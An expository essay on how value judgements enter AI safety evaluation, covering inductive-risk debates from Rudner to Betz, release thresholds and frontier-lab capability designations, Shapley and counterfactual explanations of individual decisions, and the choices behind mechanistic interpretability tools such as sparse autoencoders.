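Even when a safety score is reliable, somebody has to decide whether it is good enough to justify releasing the system. Tests cover a limited number of cases, so a system that passes may still be dangerous, and one that fails may be harmless. Either mistake can do harm, a problem philosophers call inductive risk. They have argued since the 1950s about whether researchers can leave other people to weigh those harms.

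### Rudner's argument

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that they can't. He thought earlier critics of neutrality had relied on weak arguments, for example that scientists need values to choose a problem. Their opponents could reply that this choice comes before the science starts. Rudner's own argument is about accepting results:

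1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious, morally, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make moral judgements as part of their work.

He compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. The drug's makers should demand much stronger evidence before they accept that their product is safe. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that setting off the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

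Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* gives a similar pair of cases for machine learning. A program that recognises human shapes is good enough for switching on office lights if it is right 70% of the time, but a self-driving car needs one that is nearly perfect.

Rudner thought that statisticians make the same judgement when they choose a significance level. At the common level of 5%, a researcher who tests a system with no fault will wrongly report a fault about one time in twenty. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms, but the researcher will miss more real faults unless the test is larger. Rudner quoted a textbook remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. He thought that researchers who use 5% out of habit have still accepted a particular balance between the two errors, even if they never think about morality.

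### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, disputed the first premise. He agreed that anyone who accepts a hypothesis must consider how bad a mistake would be, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. They should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do.

His main example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to know whether to give it to children, and a vet whether to give it to pet monkeys. The same probability that the vaccine is safe might be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children. A scientist who just accepts the hypothesis that it is safe will serve either the doctor or the vet badly, and choosing the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is wrong for everyone with less at stake. If the scientist gives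 them both the probability, each can make the right decision.

The example applies well to general-purpose AI systems. A developer's single verdict that a chatbot is "safe" cannot suit both a hospital where nurses check every answer and a company that sells the chatbot as a companion for lonely people.

Jeffrey acknowledged that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and that it would be hard to use in practice even with such a theory. He also acknowledged that it looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability to them.

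Rudner had already answered the proposal in 1953. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 5%, and has therefore judged the evidence for that figure to be good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious to his view.

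Later defenders of Jeffrey's position, as Johnson describes them, say that having a degree of confidence isn't an act, so nobody has to justify it by its consequences. Their critics answer that this is true only of an ideal reasoner who updates perfectly on all the evidence, whereas real scientists settle on a figure and publish it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because public decisions differ from private ones.

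Rudner's answer seems right about published figures, but Jeffrey's proposal still helps, because a mistake about a probability often matters less than a mistake about whether to release a system. If a developer would release a system at any risk below 20%, mistaking a 4% risk for 6% wouldn't change its decision. If its limit is 5%, the same mistake could reverse the decision. So testers need some idea of the consequences of a wrong decision to know how precise their estimate has to be.

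### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a developer must either release a system or withhold it, and the probability that the system is dangerous is p. Releasing a dangerous system is a missed danger, which costs C_miss. Withholding a safe one is a false alarm, which costs C_false, for example in treatments that patients go without. Both costs are measured against the right decision, which therefore costs nothing:

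| | The system is dangerous | The system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Release it | C_miss | 0 |
| Withhold it | 0 | C_false |

The expected cost of releasing the system is p × C_miss, and the expected cost of withholding it is (1 − p) × C_false. Withholding is better when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Adding p × C_false to both sides and dividing by the sum of the costs gives the rule:

withhold when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

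Suppose the probability p that a system is dangerous is 5%. If releasing a dangerous system (a missed danger) is as bad as withholding a safe one (a false alarm), the threshold for withholding is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, and the developer should release the system. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, and the developer should withhold it. The decision changes when a missed danger is 19 times as bad, because the threshold is then 5%.

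This is a simple case of Jeffrey's rule for choosing between any two actions, which depends only on the differences between their outcomes. It also helps show what people disagree about. If two people agree that p is 5% but reach different verdicts, they disagree about how bad the outcomes would be, and further tests of the system won't settle that. Better tests might resolve the disagreement if they agree about the outcomes but one thinks p is 5% and the other thinks it is 0.5%.

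Jeffrey illustrated his rule with someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. The skater can't limit how far they fall in if the ice breaks, but a developer can limit the harm from a dangerous system by releasing it to a few customers first or disabling its most dangerous functions. If such precautions prevented 90% of the harm from a missed danger, then in the example a missed danger would be 9.9 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 99 times. The threshold would rise to about 9%, and a system with a 5% chance of being dangerous would now pass. A developer can therefore change the decision by claiming that its safeguards work, so that claim needs as much evidence as the claim about the system itself.

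Often nobody can give a defensible figure for p. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the release decision, this means withholding the system whenever a missed danger would be worse than a false alarm, however unlikely the danger is. Jeffrey considered this rule too pessimistic for general use, because it amounts to assuming that the worst will happen whatever we choose. He thought that extreme caution is sometimes wise but admitted that he had no account of when.

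### Choices made before the result

Jeffrey's division of labour assumes that values are relevant only after the evidence has been gathered. In *Inductive risk and values in science*, Douglas (2000) argues that errors with moral consequences can also arise earlier, when researchers choose a method or describe their data, and that scientists should consider those consequences at each stage.

Her examples come from research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Researchers studying whether dioxins cause cancer had to choose a significance level, interpret ambiguous data, and decide whether to assume that a harmless dose exists. Wrongly concluding that dioxins cause cancer would lead regulators to close useful businesses needlessly, while missing a real risk would leave the public exposed to it.

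AI testers face similar choices. Gringras had to decide whether unreadable answers counted as unsafe, and METR had to decide how to count attempts at cheating. Counting all doubtful answers as unsafe produces more false alarms, while leaving them out means missing more dangers.

These early choices cause a problem for the threshold rule. If testers count every doubtful answer as unsafe, and a regulator then applies a strict limit of 1%, the decision reflects both the testers' caution and the regulator's. The regulator may not know this unless the testers publish their choices and show how different choices would change the score.

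Such choices may not always express a value. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, imagines a scientist who settles an arbitrary choice by rolling a die, and points out that it is hard to say which moral view she has adopted. But he thinks Douglas has a stronger argument, based on responsibility. On this argument, a scientist whose choice could lead to people being poisoned ought to think about that before she makes it, and rolling a die doesn't excuse her from doing so.

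### Betz's hedged claims

Betz accepts that scientists who must give a plain answer under uncertainty have to take moral risks, but he denies that they must give one. They can report a range, repeat the analysis with different assumptions, or say what follows if one accepts a certain rate of error. He favors this approach because he thinks elected institutions should set society's goals, and that they lose some of that power if experts build their own goals into the findings.

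Douglas anticipated this defence in her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*. In a passage that Betz quotes, she objects, as Rudner had, that a scientist must still judge whether a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until the evidence supports it beyond reasonable doubt. In the extreme case, they can say that they don't know. The weakened claim should be as certain as the facts that officials already take for granted, such as that plutonium is toxic or that coal burns. Officials could in principle be wrong about these, but they don't need to consider that possibility when planning a power station.

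His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Its guidance recommends a form of statement for each of six levels of knowledge. Scientists who know only whether a quantity will rise or fall should report that, and give probabilities only when they can support them. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the panel still has to "translate" its claims. Anyone who turns several pages of qualifications into advice a minister can use must indeed decide which qualifications to keep.

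*To hedge or not to hedge* gives a different reason for hedging, which is that public decisions should rest on claims people can justify by shared standards. On this view, scientists should hedge when the unhedged claim depends on standards that many people reject. They would often need to hedge "This chatbot is safe", but not a bare count of the requests it refused.

Betz's defence works well for many reports, but its weak point is the idea that some doubts are too small to matter to any decision. Whether a doubt is too small depends on the stakes, as Rudner's example of the atomic bomb shows. A one-in-a-million chance of a calculation error is irrelevant to the design of a car park, but it would be serious if the error could start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

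Hedging also doesn't avoid value judgements when a system has to act. Johnson grants for the sake of argument that a program could calculate probabilities without relying on values, but points out that most programs also classify things. A filter that blocks dangerous requests may estimate a 30% chance that a chemistry question comes from a poisoner, but it must then answer or refuse. Someone has to choose the cut-off, and must weigh the same two possible harms as a developer deciding whether to release a system.

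Even a program that only reports a score may influence the decision. The company behind COMPAS describes the software as a tool for the first of five steps in managing a case, with interpretation and planning left to practitioners. But Johnson cites evidence that risk scores sway judges' rulings. A probability from a trusted source can have much the same effect as a verdict, even if its developers didn't intend it to.

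### "Cannot rule out"

AI developers have their own versions of these thresholds. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability in several fields. A model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Models at the High level, which is below Critical, need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

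On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It paused internal work on Astra where that work didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September, it designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

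The burden of proof differed between the two statements. In August, OpenAI tightened its controls without having shown that Astra was Critical, so anyone who wanted to continue under the old controls would have needed evidence that it wasn't. The September designation was a finding that Astra was Critical. If the company had waited for that finding before tightening its controls, work could have continued unchanged for another 25 days.

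"Cannot rule out" also closely resembles one of Betz's hedges, "We have not been able to refute, that …", and it involves a value judgement even though it looks purely factual. Nobody can strictly rule out anything about a system as complicated as Astra, so a company that says it cannot rule out a danger must mean that the remaining chance is too large to dismiss. How large is too large depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. An outsider can't tell from the phrase whether the company puts the chance at 2% or 60%, and so can't tell how cautious the company is being.

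Ruling out a danger is hard because tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. One successful attack on a well-protected system is strong evidence that a model can carry out such attacks, but a hundred failures could be due to a poor harness or too little time rather than a lack of ability.

Despite the designation, OpenAI began giving customers access to Astra on 3 September, in a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and kept the full abilities for a small group. Since it had accepted that the model was dangerous without safeguards, it then had to decide whether to accept the hypothesis that the safeguards would hold. The burden is on the company to show that they are good enough, which again raises Rudner's question of how much evidence is enough.

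Anthropic reasoned similarly about weapons in May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, it said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It applied the stricter protections anyway because, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out. Under this approach, uncertainty is a reason to add protections, and the harm from a false alarm is mostly that some protections were unnecessary. That is far less harmful than abandoning a model unnecessarily, so a low threshold for acting is easier to accept.

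The harm from missing a danger also depends on the danger. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, covers thresholds for biological weapons, chemical weapons and the speed of AI research. A biological weapon can spread far beyond its targets, whereas a chemical weapon usually does its damage near where it is released. The rule therefore supports allowing a smaller chance of missing a biological danger than a chemical one.

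Faster research is harder to fit into the rule because it isn't a harm in itself. It may produce new medicines, or it may produce dangerous systems before anyone has learned to control them. Two people could agree on how much a model speeds up research and still disagree about whether the speedup is a harm.

### Fixing the failure rate in advance

The obvious remedy for hidden thresholds is to state them before testing. Levy and Perl (2026) propose a way to do this in *Bounding the Black Box*. They object that the European Union's AI Act and other major frameworks require risks to be acceptable without giving a numerical threshold or a method for checking whether a system meets it. They model their approach on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than about once in a billion hours.

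Their scheme has two stages. In the first, a public authority sets the acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of conditions, ε, in which the system must work. Levy and Perl acknowledge that engineering alone can't determine either. They compare δ to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some people will die in accidents even when drivers obey it.

In the second stage, the developer estimates how often the system fails within that range. For a car's emergency braking system, this would mean collecting photographs of pedestrians that the system recognises correctly and altering each one many times, for example by adding glare or simulated scratches on the lens. A statistical tool, RoMA, records the system's confidence score for its most likely wrong answer to each altered photograph. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), or can be transformed to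 follow one, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often an alteration would cause a mistake. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the estimates over all the photographs and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if this upper limit on its failure rate is no higher than δ.

Setting a limit in advance would settle some disputes that otherwise arise once the results are known. Draelos and colleagues, for example, saw a 5% rate of unsafe medical answers as both good and bad news. If a limit of 3% had been fixed beforehand, the chatbot would have failed. Anyone who thought the limit too strict could have argued about it without disputing the test, but nobody could have changed it to suit the result. It would still be unclear who should have the power to set the limit.

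The scheme separates one value judgement, the choice of δ, from the measurement, so two authorities could apply different values of δ to the same estimate. The scheme's other choices are harder to divide into value judgements and engineering decisions.

One of these is the level of confidence. Levy and Perl use the example of 99%, which means that a system that is really worse than δ should have at most a 1% chance of passing. They say that regulators and laws must allow for this chance, but the authority's two figures in the first stage don't include it. Somebody must decide whether 1% is low enough, which is the judgement Rudner described.

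The margin for sampling error is another. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that is safe to use for almost any data but very cautious. To be 99% confident that the average over n photographs is within a margin t of the true rate, on the side that matters for safety, the developer needs

n ≥ ln(100) / (2t²)

The margin can't be larger than δ, or even a system with no recorded failures would be refused. For a δ of 1%, the formula requires about 23,000 photographs. A simpler test, which counts passes and failures, would need only 459 trials to support the same limit if the system never failed. For a δ of one in a billion, which Levy and Perl borrow from aviation for their braking example, the formula requires about 2.3 billion billion photographs.

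Levy and Perl acknowledge that such caution could make developers abandon models that are safe enough. This caution favours false alarms over missed dangers within the stage that is supposed to be technical. They present the braking system as a proof of concept and leave certifying a real system to future work.

The estimates may not be accurate enough for very strict limits. In one check on a language model, RoMA's estimate differed from the true figure by 0.17 percentage points. That error is small for most purposes, but it is more than a million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

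The scheme also leaves out much of what people mean by safety. It covers accidental failures but not deliberate attacks, so it couldn't have settled whether Astra was safe to release. It doesn't cover fairness or conditions outside the agreed range either. Levy and Perl admit that choosing this range involves subjective judgement, and that a bad choice could lead to a certificate for a system that is dangerous in use.

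For chatbots, the method may influence that choice. When researchers simulated typing errors by changing single letters, the model's confidence often didn't follow a normal distribution, so RoMA's formal guarantee no longer held. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing or redefining the range when this happens, for example by replacing words with others of similar meaning. A hospital's chatbot could then receive a certificate that doesn't cover misspelt questions. Draelos and colleagues' test also left these out.

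## Explaining single decisions: feature attribution and counterfactuals

A failure rate describes how a system performs over many cases, but someone whose loan application is rejected usually wants an explanation of that one decision. Two kinds of tool are meant to provide one. *Feature attribution* divides the credit for an output among the input features, such as income and age. A *counterfactual explanation* names a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. Both describe how outputs depend on inputs, while mechanistic interpretability studies the computation in between.

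People want such explanations for different reasons, so one list of numbers is unlikely to serve them all. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) describes software that predicts which police officers are at risk of misconduct. Its developers want to catch errors, such as a model that relies on information recorded after the incident. A senior officer wants to know whether to trust the predictions, and a flagged officer wants to dispute a wrong record or find out how to lower the score.

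### Sharing out one prediction

An attribution tool takes a model and one input and returns a number for each feature. Many use the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its players. These tools treat the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

The calculation starts from a *baseline*, a reference input for comparison. It changes the features one at a time from the baseline's values to the applicant's, and records how much each change moves the output. The amounts can depend on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

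φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the change in output when feature i switches to the applicant's value after those in S have switched.

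Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties: the credits add up to the whole amount, players who contribute identically get equal credit, a player who never contributes gets none, and the credits for two games combined are the sums of the credits for each. Somebody has to choose v before the rule can be applied, so the proof doesn't establish that every prediction has one correct explanation. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out that there are many ways to apply the rule to a model, with very different results, and consider the uniqueness result meaningless as a defence of any one of them.

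### Three answers about one applicant

Suppose a lender's model multiplies income (x₁, in tens of thousands of dollars) by years at the current address (x₂), so that f = x₁ × x₂. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has lived at the same address for two years has inputs (4, 2) and scores 8.

The baseline (0, 0) represents someone with no income who has just moved in. If income changes first, the score stays at 4 × 0 = 0, and changing years at address then adds 8. If years at address changes first, it adds nothing, and income then adds 8. Each feature therefore averages 4. If the baseline is instead (0, 2), someone with no income but the same two years at an address, income adds 8 in either order and years at address adds nothing. With a baseline of (4, 0), years at address adds 8 in either order and income adds nothing.

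| Baseline | Credit to income | Credit to address |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0): no income, just moved in | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 2): no income, same time at address | 8 | 0 |
| (4, 0): same income, just moved in | 0 | 8 |

The model and its output never change. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use almost the same example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that each answer is valid for its own comparison.

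A more realistic baseline might be an average applicant at (3, 3), who scores 9. Income then gets +2.5 and address −3.5, which add up to −1, the applicant's difference from the average score. The applicant's two years at their address, which counted in their favour with the (0, 0) baseline, now count against them.

Many tools use a baseline of all zeros by default. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the meaning of zero can be arbitrary, so this default may be less neutral than it looks. If a programmer has recorded men as 0 and women as 1, the baseline compares every applicant with a man, and reversing the code would make it compare them with a woman.

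### Compared with whom?

According to research summarised in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), people usually explain an event by contrasting it with something that didn't happen. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) therefore want whoever needs the explanation to choose the comparison deliberately. For example, they would explain why an essay got a B+ by comparing it with essays that got an A−, rather than with all the essays.

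They tried this on a model of loan defaults, which had rejected a high-income borrower because of a risk score of 0.28. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, recently opened accounts contributed 0.10 to the score, while income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants, recently opened accounts contributed 0.11, and the other three contributed 0.02 or 0.03 each. Recently opened accounts were the main reason in both comparisons, but only the second showed the borrower three further weaknesses.

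The same choice arises in American law. Lenders who refuse credit must give their main reasons, in practice no more than four. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, quote official guidance suggesting that lenders find these reasons by looking for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either people who only just passed or all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal, and Barocas and colleagues say it isn't clear whether lenders use either.

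The choice of baseline is often purely practical. An engineer who wants to know why a customer's score fell overnight can use yesterday's data as the baseline. The choice becomes a moral or legal matter when it determines whether a person can learn of a possible wrong. A woman who suspects that a lender rejected her because of her sex needs a comparison that includes men. She learns nothing about her suspicion from a comparison with accepted women, because her sex matches theirs and so gets no credit, just as the address got none against (0, 2).

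### Features that the model ignores

When the baseline is a group of people, the tool also needs a rule for filling in the features it hasn't yet changed. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common rules: draw the missing values at random, draw values that fit the known features, or follow a model of what causes what.

Merrick and Taly show what difference this makes with an imaginary moving company whose model hires every man and no women, regardless of whether they can lift. In its data, 90% of applicants are men and all the good lifters are men. The model's average output is therefore 0.9, and its output for a man who lifts well is 1, which leaves a difference of 0.1 to explain. If the tool draws missing values at random from all applicants, it attributes the full 0.1 to his sex and nothing to lifting. If it draws only from applicants who match the known features,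 it attributes 0.05 to each. Lifting gets a share because all the good lifters are men, so knowing that an applicant lifts well is enough to predict that the model will hire him.

Merrick and Taly call the equal split misleading because the model relies on sex alone. They are right if the question is what the model uses. But matching avoids testing the model on combinations of features that don't occur in real people, and it can reveal indirect connections. If a lender's model ignores race but uses postcodes, matching can give race some credit because race helps to predict the postcode. A lawyer needs the random draw to find out whether the lender's model uses race, but may learn more from matching about whether its results differ by race.

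### "With this much more income"

Suppose the lender in the earlier example accepts scores of 10 or more. It could truthfully tell the applicant, "With $10,000 more income you would have been accepted", since 5 × 2 = 10. It could also truthfully say that six more months at the same address would have been enough, since 4 × 2.5 = 10.

Most tools report the smallest change that alters the outcome, but to compare dollars with months they need an exchange rate, which they usually take from the spread of values in the training data. If a lender's data made $10,000 equivalent to a year, its tool would recommend staying at the same address for six more months, because that is the smaller change. If its customers' incomes varied much more, so that $40,000 was equivalent to a year, the tool would recommend earning more. Neither rate reflects how hard the change would be for the applicant. Staying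 six more months may be easy for a homeowner but impossible for a tenant whose landlord is selling the house.

Barocas and colleagues list this as one of four unstated assumptions behind such explanations. Another is that people can change one feature without changing the others. Someone who takes a better-paid job to raise their income also resets their length of employment, which may count against them. In the example above, moving house for the new job would cut the applicant's score to zero.

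A third assumption is that only the loan matters to the applicant. But a person may need to change jobs for better health insurance, regardless of the effect on their credit. The last assumption is that the model stays the same while the applicant makes the change, that each step in the recommended direction improves their chances, and that the model's only outputs are yes and no. In practice, lenders retrain their models and offer different interest rates, and the advice that gets someone a high-interest loan may not help them get a low-interest one.

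Counterfactuals also reflect a view that an explanation should help people get a different result next time, whereas the reasons that American law requires are closer to a justification of the decision. If a refusal depended largely on race, an explanation that lists only the easiest changes might omit race, and the applicant might wrongly believe that they had controlled the outcome. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes changes that are necessary for a different outcome from changes that are sufficient for one, and finds that nearly all existing tools produce a single type of sufficient change.

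The lender could give better advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting this information would invade the applicant's privacy. It could offer several counterfactuals and let the applicant choose, but each one reveals more of a model the lender wants to keep secret. Barocas and colleagues think lenders should at least have to disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, because a lender that chooses which interest rate to explain could choose the most profitable one.

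### When methods disagree

Gradient methods, an alternative to Shapley values, measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each feature. For the applicant at (4, 2), the gradient is 2 for income and 4 for address, because another $10,000 would add 2 points and another year would add 4. Some tools multiply each gradient by the applicant's value for that feature, which gives 8 and 8. All of these calculations are correct, but they give different answers about whether address matters more than income.

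In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (February 2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues measured how often explanation methods disagree. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often run into such disagreements. They then compared six popular methods using six measures. Four of these measured how many top-ranked features two explanations shared, and how many of those also had the same rank, the same sign (for or against the outcome), or both. The other two compared how the explanations ordered a chosen set of features.

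One of their models was a neural network that imitated COMPAS ratings using seven features of a defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of these features were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Comparing only the top five features makes the methods look more alike, because any two lists of five from seven must share at least three.

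The methods disagreed more on news articles, where each word was a feature. Most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank less than 10% of the time. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the pieces being scored. Two methods that scored whole regions had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

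Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. When there was a disagreement, participants chose KernelSHAP, a Shapley method, in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide here, because one purpose of an explanation is to reveal when a model relies on something unexpected.

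The study is best known for finding that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements between explanations or didn't know how to resolve them. That figure comes from only 14 people who said they met such disagreements at work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two proposed measuring which explanation fitted the model better. When explanations differ, people can also choose the ones that make an unfair model look fair.

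*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responded by training models so that explanation methods agree more. That might spare users some confusion, but it changes the model without settling which question the explanation should answer. In a 2026 review, Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only if both use the same choices, such as the baseline, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those choices. Their review explains many disagreements but doesn't repeat the experiment, so it can't show whether practitioners now choose any better.

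### Exact answers to a chosen question

A defender of neutrality can accept all of this and say that the disputes are about which question to ask. Once someone has chosen the question, many answers are exact. A lender and a rejected applicant would both get 4 and 4 against the baseline (0, 0). For the seven COMPAS features, Krishna and colleagues could run all 128 combinations and calculate the Shapley values exactly. Counterfactuals are even easier to check, since anyone with access to the model can enter the changed application and see whether it passes.

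This is a good reply to the view that attributions are just opinions, but specifying the question requires choosing which output to explain as well as a baseline. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) gives a case in which two features tie when the tool explains a model's raw score, but one ranks higher when it explains the probability calculated from that score.

Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature and passes a million at 20, so tools for larger models usually work from samples. Merrick and Taly explained one prediction of bicycle rentals using 100 reference cases and estimated that the hour of the day had lowered it by 10 rentals. The 95% confidence interval ran from −36 to 15, so the hour may instead have raised it. Using all the test data narrowed the interval to between 0 and 5.1. The hour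 mattered more than any other feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons, but its average effect was small because its positive and negative effects mostly cancelled out.

Even the exact answer of 4 and 4 relies on a convention, which is to split the credit equally. Relative to the baseline (0, 0), neither income nor address raises the score without the other. Equal shares make sense for players who each have a claim to the winnings, but features have no such claim. It would be just as accurate to tell the applicant that income and address raise the score only in combination.

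The lender also normally selects the method and the baseline before the applicant sees anything. Without the disclosure that Barocas and colleagues call for, the applicant can't know that another comparison might have produced different reasons. An attribution also can't settle whether the lender should consider how long people have lived at their address, a criterion that disadvantages anyone who has recently had to move.

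## Explaining the internals: mechanistic interpretability

Feature attribution can show that a lender's model relies on an applicant's address, but not how it uses the address to produce a score. Mechanistic interpretability studies that intermediate computation. Researchers must make a series of choices before they can describe the computation in words that people understand, although the computation itself is the same whoever studies it and so seems to offer a way out of the disputes over baselines.

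### From a refusal to an explanation

A team that wants to know how a chatbot comes to refuse dangerous requests must first decide which requests count as dangerous and which replies count as refusals.

Researchers must then choose what to study inside the network. As the network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. One option is to study the neuron, which produces one of these numbers, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers therefore also study directions, which are fixed combinations of many neurons, and circuits, which are connected parts that together carry out a task. A direction that a tool has picked out and stored in a dictionary is called a *feature*. In feature attribution, the word instead refers to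 an input such as income.

Once the tool has found features, somebody has to name them, usually by reading the passages of text in which a feature is active and looking for what they have in common. A feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" might be named "mathematics". Dictionaries typically have between 16,000 and 260,000 features, so another language model usually does the reading.

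A feature's name is only a hypothesis, which the team can test by switching the feature off, strengthening it, or copying its activity from one run of the model into another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for deciding whether activity in a network represents something, such as danger. The activity must carry information about whether a request is dangerous. The model must also use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at refusing dangerous requests. Finally, copying the activity from a dangerous request into a harmless one should make the model more likely to treat the harmless one as dangerous.

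The last decision is when to stop refining an explanation. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it. By this definition, an explanation may be good enough for one goal but not for another.

### What a sparse autoencoder trades away

The best-known tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active units from a large dictionary. It takes the list of activations at one place in the model, h, and turns it into a longer list, z, which gives the strength of each feature in the dictionary. Most of these strengths are zero. It then adds the features together at those strengths to produce ĥ, a reconstruction of h. In the standard version, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe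 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, training minimises the average over a large body of text of

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The researcher chooses the number λ, which determines how much error is worth accepting for a sparser description.

Suppose an activation is exactly the sum of three features of unit length, at right angles to one another, with strengths of 3, 1.5 and 0.8. With the dictionary fixed, minimising the formula reduces each strength by λ/2, or to zero if the strength is less than λ/2. If λ is 0.4, the strengths become 2.8, 1.3 and 0.6. If λ is 2, they become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the third feature disappears from the description. A higher λ therefore gives a shorter list that is easier to read but leaves out more of what the network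 did. If the third feature was a faint signal of doubt about a user's story, the researcher would not see it.

One popular alternative, called TopK, keeps only the k strongest features for each activation, with k often between 32 and 150. This avoids shrinking the strengths of the features it keeps, but it still discards weak ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses TopK assumes that features are rarely both weak and important. This assumption is about how networks work, so researchers could find evidence against it without settling any moral question.

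Researchers can also test a given λ or k by putting the reconstruction back into the model and measuring how much worse the model predicts text, but they still have to decide how much worse is acceptable.

### Interpreting at a given precision

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation of a network is theory-laden, meaning that it depends on the concepts and assumptions the interpreter starts with. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that the network stores concepts as directions and that only a few are active at a time. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because no method can separate mixed-up concepts without assuming something about how the data are structured.

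Ayonrinde and Jaburi also call explanations value-laden, because the best one depends on what the interpreter wants to do with it. Someone who wants to make a crude change to a model's behaviour needs less detail than someone who wants to guarantee that behaviour. The pair quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." A perfectly precise explanation would include all the network's noise and be about as hard to understand as the network itself. They add that the interpreter must choose how to measure precision. One account of a chatbot might be better at predicting whether it refuses, and another at predicting the exact words it uses.

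The saying seems right, but it doesn't show that explanations depend on moral or political values. A hiker needs a more detailed map than a driver, but whether the map shows a path in the right place doesn't depend on who is using it. Two engineers with opposite politics would need about the same precision to fix the same fault in a chatbot. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have shown that explanations depend on purposes, and they reject the value-free ideal on these grounds, but that ideal concerns only moral, political and similar values.

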